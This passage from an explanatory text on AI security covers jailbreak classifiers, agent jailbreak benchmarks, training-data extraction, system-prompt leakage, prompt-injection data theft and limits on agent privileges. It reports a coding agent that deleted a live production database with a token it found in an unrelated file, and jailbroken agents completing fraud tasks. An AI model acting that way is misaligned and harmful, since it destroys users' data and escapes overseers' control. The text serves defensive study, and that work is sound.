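In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the approach. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through innocent material, and the model put it back together. Others got the model to reply in coded language, which looked harmless to a classifier that read the reply without the question. Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the two together.

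This worked better but took 50% more compute, so Cunningham and colleagues put a lighter classifier in front to decide which exchanges needed a closer look. In the final version, the first check is a probe of the main model's internal activity, which adds almost no compute because the model has already done those calculations. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system decides whether to block the exchange using a weighted average of the two scores.

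The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a high-risk weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk weaknesses found | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
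| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and second classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell, but the security gain from the last step is less certain. If the final system were only as secure as the two-stage one, and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, testers making 198,000 attempts would still find at most one weakness about 48% of the time. The final system did go 30 hours before anyone found its one weakness, and that attack couldn't get answers to all eight questions in the required detail. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

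Wei and colleagues had warned that a filter less capable than the model it guards will miss attacks it can't interpret. The probe partly addresses this problem because it uses the guarded model's own processing of the text.

The final system refuses one query in 2,000. Some of those queries were presumably harmful, so it should wrongly refuse even fewer. But most people never ask about dangerous chemistry or biology, so an average over all traffic is a poor guide to how often the system refuses people who ask for good reasons. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

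### Results for the latest models

Anthropic now relies heavily on safeguards to decide who can use its strongest public model. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A jailbreak that defeated Fable's safeguards could therefore give an anonymous user abilities that Anthropic means to reserve for approved organisations.

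A jailbreak technique that worked on the earlier Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a new one.

Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1. The company chose a wide safety margin because the model was better at cyber tasks, and it acknowledges that the classifiers still block some harmless uses. The classifiers make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

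OpenAI has improved its models' refusals. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports better resistance over longer sequences of actions. An 8.5% failure rate could still give a persistent attacker plenty of openings, so much depends on the company's other defenses, which include classifiers and a later search for abuse.

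These results don't show which company's models are harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's percentage is how often a model refused requests in one field, while Anthropic's finding is about the worst jailbreak testers found. Anthropic's finding also depends on how long the testers looked and how skilled they were.

### When the jailbroken model is an agent

A chatbot can write a fake bank message, but the employee has to send it. An agent with the shop's tools could also look up the customer's address and send the message itself. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) tested whether jailbroken models can complete harmful tasks like this.

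The benchmark has 110 plainly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Variations that leave out details or add hints bring the total to 440. Each task requires two to eight tools, often in a particular order. The tools are simulated and have no outside effects. Most of the grading uses fixed checks, such as whether the agent sent money to the right account, and another model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is plausible. An agent can earn partial credit. Each task also has a harmless counterpart, which shows how well the agent performs when it has no reason to refuse.

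Andriushchenko and colleagues took a jailbreak written for chatbots, adapted it slightly and used the same wording for every model. The table gives results for four models from 2024.

| Model | Harm score, direct request | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, direct request | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 48.9% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 85.2% | 16.7% |
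| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 56.1% | 78.4% | 3.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Mistral Large 2 rarely refused harmful requests even without a jailbreak, and GPT-4o refused only about half of them. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that safety training developed for chat may not carry over fully to agents.

The jailbreak also did little to reduce the models' abilities. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't refuse, it scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks and 82% on the harmless versions. StrongREJECT found a larger loss of ability, perhaps because many of the techniques it tested disguised the request, which gives the model extra work. AgentHarm's tasks are fairly easy, and its imitation tools are simpler than real systems, so a high score doesn't mean an agent could carry out a serious crime from start to finish.

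An agent may refuse a request only after it has started acting on it. Andriushchenko and colleagues had to check every message for refusals because some came after several tool calls. A filter on the final reply can also act too late. Mia and colleagues tried nine attacks on agents built from two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that a defence could make the final reply safe while the agent's plans, memory or tool calls remained unsafe. If an agent can send email, a safeguard has to check each action before the software carries it out.

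### Harm without a break-in

The employee who obtained the fake bank message used an authorised account and read nobody else's files. The objection that this breached nobody's security, and that similar text may be available elsewhere, is fairly convincing for many single answers. StrongREJECT's requests are for information that is easy to find, so a high score shows that a safeguard failed but not that anyone became more dangerous.

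The objection is weaker for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues argue that to carry out a complex weapons project, someone without expertise would need a model to help with most of the steps, give specific detail, and answer reliably, because they can't spot mistakes. A single lucky answer doesn't provide all of this, but a universal jailbreak could. The people at risk are outside the conversation, and they face the same danger whether or not the attacker used a legitimate account.

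It therefore makes sense to judge a jailbreak by how much it would help someone cause serious harm. Anthropic's weapons classifiers fit this approach, since they focus on a few dangerous subjects and leave milder ones to the model's refusals. Agents weaken the objection further, because their tools can affect other people directly. If the shop's assistant sends the fake message, the customer may lose her password even though nobody broke into the shop's systems.

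### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, are available to download. Someone who runs a copy doesn't have to use the developer's classifiers, and the developer can't monitor their conversations or cut off their access.

Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals, after which they don't need a jailbreak. The makers of Dolphin did this to the open model Mixtral 8×7B, and Souly and colleagues found that Dolphin often gave detailed answers to harmful requests. They had added it to their study because few of their jailbreak techniques worked well on the other models.

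Developers also can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic could put a new classifier in front of Fable 5 for every user, but someone who has downloaded an open model can keep the old version indefinitely. Removing dangerous material from the data before pretraining is more durable because a model can't easily reveal what it never learned, though a search tool or further training might supply the missing knowledge. Jailbreak resistance still matters when a company offers an open model through its own service, because users there can't change the weights and the company can add classifiers.

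## Extracting sensitive data from weights, context and connected systems

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also gets whatever it memorised in training, which may include people's addresses and phone numbers. An assistant can also leak data from its context, which holds everything it has just read, and from the files and mailboxes its tools can reach.

The right remedy also depends on whether a leak is deliberate extraction or accidental disclosure. Limiting the number of questions hinders an attacker who needs to ask thousands, but it doesn't prevent an employee from accidentally causing a leak with a single question.

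### What a model memorises

A database can restrict a salary record to the payroll manager, but a model's weights have no such permissions. Every user queries the same weights, so if the model learned the record in training, any user might be able to extract it.

A model has memorised training text if its weights encode that text, which gives the text an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. Cooper (2026) stresses in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the two are different, because a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

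*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that a large model can memorise many individual passages even if, on average, it predicts new text almost as well as its training text. Researchers had taken that similar performance as evidence that large models memorised very little. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised, and confirmed with OpenAI's help that over 600 matched the training data word for word. One sample gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

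These details were not secret, because GPT-2's training data came from public web pages and the person had posted them as contact information for a software project. Carlini and colleagues argue that repeating such details in an unrelated conversation can still breach privacy, because people share information for particular purposes. Models can also repeat memorised text by accident. Carlini and colleagues found a memorised passage among 1,000 sample outputs from GPT-3 that OpenAI had published.

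Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, defined a training string as extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They recovered over 10,000 different training examples with $200 worth of queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised personal information.

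The attack worked only on that model, and OpenAI had 90 days' notice before publication. A more lasting result is that chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest strings they had recovered and gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each. The chat model completed 3.5% of them correctly, while a closely related model without the conversational training completed 75%. A developer who tested only the chat model in the ordinary way would have concluded that it had memorised very little.

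### Extraction within n tries

A test that gives a model one chance to reproduce a passage will miss passages that appear on the fifth or fiftieth. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore call a passage extractable if n independent tries produce it at least once with probability p or more. If a single try succeeds with probability q, rearranging the repetition formula gives the number of tries needed:

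n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For one passage in their tests, q was 16.2%. The usual test missed the passage because it always takes the most likely next token, and one token in the passage was only the second most likely. An attacker who let the model vary its answers would need about six tries on average, and 17 for a 95% chance of success. Repeated tries are especially useful when the attacker can recognise the right answer, and Hayes and colleagues point out that people can check a phone or credit card number elsewhere.

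An operator can cap queries below the n needed to extract a sensitive passage. OWASP recommends a cap for all users combined as well as one for each user, since attackers can spread queries over many accounts. Neither cap applies to a model the attacker has downloaded.

With enough tries, a model can produce text it never memorised if the wording is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by comparing training text with similar text that the model can't have seen. The study used OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, and 10,000 Wikipedia passages, half of them from after the model's training ended. Given the start of a passage, the model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, calculated from the later passages, was 1.84%, so predictable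 wording could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

One definition of extractable memorisation requires that the text be more probable than comparable unseen text, and that a fixed procedure produce it almost certainly within a realistic number of queries. By the first condition alone, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the novel was extractable word for word within 100,000 queries. The least probable of the memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ queries to extract, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

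The lower figure is more useful for judging privacy risk, but even it may overstate the danger, because the test gave the model the 50 tokens of the novel preceding each passage. Someone looking for a stranger's address would rarely have the text that surrounded it in the training data.

### Books from commercial models

Novels are a convenient test of memorisation, even though they are not secret, because researchers can compare a model's output with the published text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book, and divided the total by the book's length. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and recovered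 nothing.

The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of main run | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

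These are the best single runs, with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the models by risk. Most attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. GPT-4.1's low figure is partly due to a refusal at the end of the first chapter, and the model may have memorised more than it produced.

Further training might bring out more. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a disputed paper, describes training GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, then testing them on books left out of that training. According to Cooper, who also worked on the two studies just described, the paper's headline figures, which reach 85–90% of a book, rest on an invalid measure. It counts matches of only five words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also pools 100 outputs for each excerpt, which together contain about 100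 times as much text as the book, and the prompts may give away some of the wording.

The paper has no comparison with unseen books to show how much these problems inflate the result. But Cooper accepts its separate finding that the models reproduced some passages hundreds of words long, and considers it very plausible that further training could reveal a lot of memorised text.

Results for books are a poor guide to how often models leak personal details. A famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, in full and in quotations, while a private person's address may appear once. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found no personal information in the text that its tests showed Gemma 3 models had memorised. The tests also found about 24 times as much near-copying as exact copying, so a test that looks only for exact matches would miss most of the copied text. The finding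 on personal information also calls for caution because an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo recovered personal data that ordinary tests would have missed.

### Deduplication and private training

One remedy is deduplication, or removing repeated text from the training data, because models memorise repeated text more easily. Carlini and colleagues recommended it but warned that it couldn't prevent every attack. Nasr and colleagues later compared two sizes of the open Pythia model, each trained with and without deduplication. Their estimate of the number of extractable 50-token sequences fell by 5% for the smaller model and hardly at all for the larger one. They blame deduplication that was too coarse. Even a finer method would probably leave in an address that appears in several differently worded documents.

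Differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any one training sequence can affect the model. During training, each batch of text slightly changes the model's weights. The training program caps how much any one sequence can contribute to that change, then adds random noise. As a result, adding or removing one sequence can multiply the probability of any particular outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance called δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

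Google used this method for the whole of pretraining. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe a model with one billion parameters, an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. An ε of 2 makes the factor about 7.4. They tested roughly a million samples of the training data and detected no memorisation, exact or approximate. But the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. It scored 11% on a trivia test, while a non-private Google model of the same size scored 40%.

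The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens and treats each copy of a repeated sequence as separate. Some documents could appear in the training data up to seven times. For seven copies together, ε would be 14 and the factor would rise to about 1.2 million, so the guarantee would give very little protection. Facts mentioned in many documents have the same problem. Developers could save money by using private training only for a later stage, but Sinha and colleagues warn that this protects only the later data and does not remove what the model memorised in pretraining.

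Private training may also make models less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-J, an older open model, on recent Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For articles about AI, an average of 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary training and 31.6% after private training with an ε of 8. The original model, which had not been trained on the articles, scored 32.9%. The researchers found that private training led the model to produce false facts rather than simply leave out rare ones. This is a serious drawback in medicine, where the case for privacy is also strongest.

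A firm like the kitchenware shop can avoid most of this by not training a model on customer records. If the assistant instead looks up records when it needs them, the firm can still delete them or restrict who sees them.

### Why an instruction can't keep a secret

When the model looks up a record, the record's exact text is added to its context, which also holds the system prompt. Suppose the shop's system prompt contains a password for the courier's website, a rule that refunds over £100 need a manager, and an instruction never to reveal any of this.

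An instruction to keep a password secret makes the model less likely to write it in a reply, but nothing stops it from doing so. The assistant has already read the password when a stranger's question arrives, and the stranger can keep rewording the question. With access control, software would check who was asking and release the password only to someone with permission.

A model can also reveal information without quoting it. It might translate or paraphrase the rule about refunds, which would get past a filter that searches for the original wording. It could also reveal the rule by following it, since a customer who gets a £100 refund immediately but has to wait for a £101 refund can work out the limit.

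OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep passwords and similar data out of it. SecureFlag, a security training company, adds that the wording of a prompt is usually less of a risk than the mistakes it exposes, such as a stored password or a reliance on the model to enforce an important rule.

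The shop can fix both mistakes with ordinary software. The courier tool can add the password after the model has written its tool call, so the password never enters the context. The refund tool can reject any amount over £100 unless a manager has approved it. A stranger who then obtained the whole system prompt would learn how the shop handles complaints but couldn't use it to log in or get a larger refund. These changes don't keep the prompt private, which may matter to a firm that put a lot of work into writing it. The model can still misuse the courier tool without seeing the password.

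OWASP renamed this risk "hidden context exposure" in the 2026 edition of its list and placed it eighth. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the category now covers any context not meant for users that an attacker can read back. Akamai, an internet security company, counts this change and a greater emphasis on agents among the most notable in the new edition.

In a simple chatbot, the system prompt may be the only hidden text. An agent's context can also contain tool descriptions, retrieved documents, saved notes and the results of earlier tool calls. A developer who guarded only the system prompt could still expose a customer's file through other parts of the context. Even a list of tools could help an attacker by revealing what the agent can do.

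### Retrieved documents, memory and other users' data

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which they search a collection of documents and copy the most relevant passages into the context before answering. Suppose the shop connects its assistant to the company's shared drive, using an account that can open every file. An employee who asks why the wage bill went up might receive a colleague's salary in the answer. That disclosure would be accidental, but an employee could get the salary deliberately in the same way. Like the compiler at Tymshare, the search uses the firm's authority when it should use only the employee's.

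The remedy is to run each search under the permissions of the person asking. A file that the employee can't open then never reaches the context, and no wording can extract it. This is much stronger than telling the model to be discreet, but it has limits:

- The permissions may be wrong. A salary spreadsheet in an open folder might go unnoticed for years until an assistant makes it easy to find.
- The search system usually keeps its own copy of the documents, so it may go on using a file after the employee has lost access to it.
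- The employee may be entitled to read something that the recipient of the answer is not. If the assistant quotes a confidential supplier contract in an email to a customer, the search broke no rule, but the contract still leaked.

Stored memory creates a similar problem over a longer period. Some assistants save notes from one conversation and add them to the context of later ones. If the whole shop shared one set of notes, a manager's remark about planned redundancies could turn up in an answer to someone about to lose their job. Keeping a separate memory for each user prevents this. OWASP also recommends recording who or what wrote each note, where the information came from and when. This log helps the firm trace a leak but won't prevent one. Deleting a customer's record also doesn't delete the notes the assistant made from it.

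Other users' data needs the firmest separation, especially if the shop offers a chatbot to the public. When a customer logs in, the software knows who she is and can pass her customer number directly to the order search, so the model can't request anyone else's orders. If the model supplies the number instead, a stranger may get it to supply another customer's, as happened with the lost order confirmation. An ordinary software bug that mixed up two customers' sessions could still defeat this separation. It's also harder to apply to the staff assistant, which needs to handle many customers' files in a morning.

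### Reading data and sending it out

To steal data through an assistant, an outsider needs a way to influence it, and the assistant must be able to both read the data and send it out. Reading a customer's file does no harm if the result goes only to an employee who is entitled to see it, and a mail tool can't leak customer data if the assistant has none.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. He repeats in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) that a system is vulnerable to data theft if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. The shop's assistant meets all three conditions because it can search customer files, read mail from strangers and send mail. The EchoLeak attack exploited the same combination.

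This model is attractive because a firm can block the theft by removing any one element, without having to detect the attack. Detection has a poor record. Willison discusses a 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks broke most of them over 90% of the time.

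The shop could stop the assistant from searching customer files. A hidden instruction in an email could still make the assistant send a message, but the message couldn't include the customer list. The inbox also contains other customers' names, addresses and complaints, so the assistant should see only the email it is answering. Without the file search, an employee would have to look up each order by hand.

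OpenAI offered a version of this choice in its Atlas browser in October 2025. In "logged out mode", the browser's agent can act on websites but can't use the user's accounts. Willison praised this mode but criticised the logged-in alternative for leaving users to judge which sites and tasks are safe.

Employees could keep untrusted content away from the assistant by describing each complaint in their own words, but reading the public inbox is most of the assistant's job. Some untrusted text might also remain, because customers write parts of their own records, such as delivery notes. An attacker could put an instruction in a delivery note and wait for an employee to ask the assistant about the order.

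Removing the outward channel is probably the shop's best option. The assistant could read the complaint, search the files and draft a reply, and an employee would send it. The shop would keep most of the benefit, but the employee would have to read each draft carefully, which gets harder after dozens of them.

Allowing the assistant to reply only to the original sender would not be enough, because the sender may be the attacker. The shop would also have to limit the file search to that sender's own orders. With both limits, a sender could obtain only their own data, provided that the software checked the address and the sender hadn't forged it.

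An assistant without a mail tool could still send data to an outside website if it can open web addresses, so the shop would also have to block those or restrict them to a short list. The description of outward communication that Willison quotes from Meta includes web requests as well as tool calls. OWASP recommends limiting the number of tool calls and outgoing requests an agent can make, with tighter limits for agents that handle untrusted content. Such a limit could stop an agent from sending out thousands of customer records one at a time, but not from attaching the whole list to a single email.

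The trifecta covers only data theft. An assistant with no access to customer files could still pay a fraudulent refund. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is meant to cover such actions too. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent should have no more than two of them in a session unless a person supervises it or there is another reliable check.

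Willison welcomed the rule but soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", even though an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to include any system that matters to the user, so an agent without access to such systems could act only somewhere isolated. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". By Ayzenberg's definition, the shop's refund system is sensitive even though it holds no secrets, and an assistant that reads strangers' emails shouldn't issue refunds unsupervised.

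## Excessive agency, or more power than the task needs

The harm an unsupervised refund tool can do depends mostly on how the shop set it up. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the weakness as one that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever made the model go wrong. The definition covers both a misread decimal point and a hidden instruction, so a developer can look for excess power without first predicting how the model will fail.

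### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP's three root causes are in different parts of a system. Excessive functionality is in the tools. The shop's customer search might also be able to delete records, because the shop installed a ready-made connector that came with both functions. OWASP's similar example is a developer who wants an agent to read documents and picks a third-party extension that can also change and delete them. Another common source is a plugin that a team tried during development, replaced with a better one but never removed. Open-ended tools have the most excess functionality. If an agent saves its files through a tool that runs any operating-system command, it can run every other command too.

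A tool has excessive permissions when the account it uses can do more than the task needs. Suppose the shop switches off the delete function, but the connector still logs in to the customer database as an administrator. The assistant can no longer call that function, but a bug in the search tool, or a new tool that shares the login, could still erase records. Shops set up connectors this way because one powerful login is easier to create than several narrow ones.

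Excessive autonomy means that a high-impact action goes ahead without an independent check. For example, employees might have to approve every refund during a trial, and the manager might drop that step after a month without mistakes. But one such month is weak evidence that the step is unnecessary. If one refund in 500 goes wrong, there is still an 82% chance that a month of 100 refunds will have no mistakes.

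OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's mail with a plugin that can also send it. A hostile email gets the assistant to look for sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer could prevent the theft by choosing a plugin that only reads mail, logging in to the mail service with read-only access, or making the user press "send" on every draft. The read-only login is more dependable than the "send" button because the mail service enforces it even if the plugin has a bug, whereas the button depends on the user reading the draft.

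A summariser can do its job without the power to send mail. The shop's assistant is a harder case because its job includes sending mail and paying refunds, so the shop has to decide how much of each power to let it keep.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it ran into a mismatched login and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token, which works as a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the database,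 and the deletion took nine seconds.

Nobody had attacked PocketOS or asked for a deletion. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, the hosting company, later recovered all the data, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

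All three root causes were present. The agent could send any command to any web address, PocketOS's token gave access to its entire Railway account, and Railway carried out the deletion immediately. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used the programming interface, which had no such delay. Railway has since added one.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. PocketOS had created it only to add and remove web domains, and Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but he concedes that the creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. Railway presumably knows which tokens it offered, but the ones he lists differ in how much of an account they cover, not in which operations they allow.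 A token limited to the right project might still have been able to delete its database.

PocketOS had never given the agent this token. A developer who reviewed the agent's list of tools would have found nothing about deleting databases, because that power came from a token in a file the agent could read. An inventory of an agent's powers therefore has to include every credential it can reach.

The agent's instructions banned destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, but that didn't prevent the deletion either. When Crane asked the model for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is poor evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model produced it after the event, in answer to a question that invited an admission. Crane makes a sounder practical argument that a system prompt is only advisory, and that tokens and the services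 behind them have to enforce the limits.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 accidents like this, in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, and its count can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many agents were running.

### What a spending limit is worth

When an attacker is involved, simple arithmetic shows how much the shop's own settings matter. Suppose 20 hostile emails reach the assistant each month and the model obeys 1% of them. That gives 0.2 incidents a month, or one every five months on average. If the refund tool pays up to £5,000, the expected monthly loss is at most

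20 × 0.01 × £5,000 = £1,000

With a limit of £50, it is at most £10. The model is equally likely to obey the emails in both cases. The table repeats the calculation for models that obey more or fewer of the emails.

| Hostile emails obeyed | Maximum expected loss, £5,000 limit | Maximum expected loss, £50 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £10,000 a month | £100 a month |
| 1% | £1,000 a month | £10 a month |
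| 0.1% | £100 a month | £1 a month |

A shop with the £50 limit and the most easily fooled model in the table has the same expected loss as a shop with the £5,000 limit and a model that is a hundred times harder to fool. A shop can change its limit in an afternoon, but it can't do much about the model.

The limit doesn't make an incident less likely. A model with a 1% chance of obeying each hostile email has about a 91% chance of obeying at least one of the 240 it receives in a year. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's 2026 list recommends designing systems on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary. David C defines the potential damage from an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools, and a developer should use that figure for the loss.

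The calculation slightly overstates how much the limit helps. One obeyed email could trigger a hundred refunds of £50, so the shop also needs a daily total. A lower limit also delays some legitimate refunds, since a customer with a broken £200 mixer must wait for an employee. The shop can't cap every loss this way. It can't set a £50 limit on leaking a customer's address, because once it leaks, it is no longer private. An attacker who learns from failures will also push the rate above 1%.

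### Least privilege

The £50 limit is an example of least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the access its task requires. AI Engineer traces the rule to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. The database or the payment service blocks anything beyond that access, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model. In one of OWASP's examples, a tool that recommends products needs to read the products table, so its login should not be able to open any other table or change any records.

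To apply the rule, someone has to know what the task is, which is easy for a product recommender and much harder for a general assistant. If the shop's assistant answers complaints on Monday and orders stock on Tuesday, it can also order stock while it reads complaints. The shop could give it a separate login for each job and withdraw each one when the job ends, but that takes work, and the PocketOS token shows that people tend to choose broad access when it is more convenient.

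An agent can still misuse a permission that its task requires. The assistant needs the refund tool to handle complaints, so least privilege lets it keep the tool even while it reads a fraudster's email. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised, and says that security teams must verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

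### Dropping to the author's privileges

The rule that David C took from Willison and Bista closes this gap by limiting the assistant to what the writer of the text it is reading could do. For example, an employee might start a session in which the assistant can search all customer files and pay refunds. Once the software fetches a customer's email, it should withdraw the assistant's permission to do anything the customer couldn't do herself. She can see her own orders and ask for a refund but can't approve one, so the assistant can look up her order and prepare a request, and the employee has to pay the refund.

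David C calls the rule attractively simple. It is simple to state, but applying it properly raises several difficulties:

- The lower privileges have to last as long as the email stays in the context, because the model could act on it at any later step. To get the refund tool back, the assistant needs a fresh context without the email.
- If emails from two customers are in the context, the assistant should do only what both of them could do. Neither may see the other's orders, so it could look up no orders at all. The shop would have to handle each complaint in a separate context.
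- Withdrawing a tool doesn't remove what the tool has already fetched. If the assistant opened the whole customer list before it read the email, the list is still in the context, and any message it sends could include part of it.
- The software has to know who wrote each piece of text, which is difficult when senders can forge addresses and customers can write notes in the shop's own records.

This is the strictest of the three limits. Under it, the morning's complaints become a stack of prepared requests. That saves the employee some typing and searching, but the shop probably had a larger benefit in mind.

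### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is looser, because it lets an unsupervised agent combine any two of untrusted input, sensitive access and the power to change things or communicate. The limit applies to a session, which lasts until the agent starts again with an empty context. Meta gives three ways to bring an email assistant within the rule. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders or work in a test environment without real data, but neither suits the shop. The third way, which does suit it, is to let the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

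An agent can also change its pair of properties partway through. In Meta's example, it first browses the internet without access to private systems, then permanently loses the ability to communicate and opens the internal files. Any hostile web page it had read would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send the files out. This order solves one of the difficulties with the privilege-drop rule, although by the end of its session the agent can report only to the person who started it.

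In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) thinks Meta's rule is the best practical advice available while nobody has a reliable defence against injection. Ayzenberg answered Willison's objection by counting any system that matters to the user as sensitive. That protects the user better than it protects other people. One of Meta's examples of a compliant design is a research assistant that reads arbitrary web pages, fills in forms and sends large numbers of requests to any address. It runs in an isolated browser with none of the user's accounts, so a hostile page can do little to the user but might still get the agent to send junk to somebody else's website. Meta lists spam among the threats that the rule doesn't address.

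Agent mistakes and excessive privileges are on the same list. Crane says the PocketOS agent was working on the company's own systems, and neither account mentions any hostile text. The agent had sensitive access and could make changes. Those are only two of the rule's properties, so the rule would have let it run unsupervised. Meta is therefore right to call the rule a supplement to least privilege, since a token with narrower permissions would have protected PocketOS better than the rule.

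### Human approval and its limits

Meta and OWASP both recommend human approval when an agent needs more power than is safe. Approval works well when the proposed action is plainly wrong. An employee who sees a £4,000 refund for a £40 kettle will probably reject it, and PocketOS would surely have refused a request to delete its live database.

Approval works less well when the action looks ordinary. If a fraudster falsely claims that a kettle is cracked, the employee sees the same email the model read. Unless the employee checks something else, such as the order history or a photograph, approval adds delay but little protection.

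If the model writes the summary of a request that the employee reads before approving it, a hidden instruction in an email could influence both the summary and the action. It is safer for ordinary software to show the recipient, amount and attachments exactly as they appear in the tool call. The agent also must not be able to approve its own request. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent by text message.

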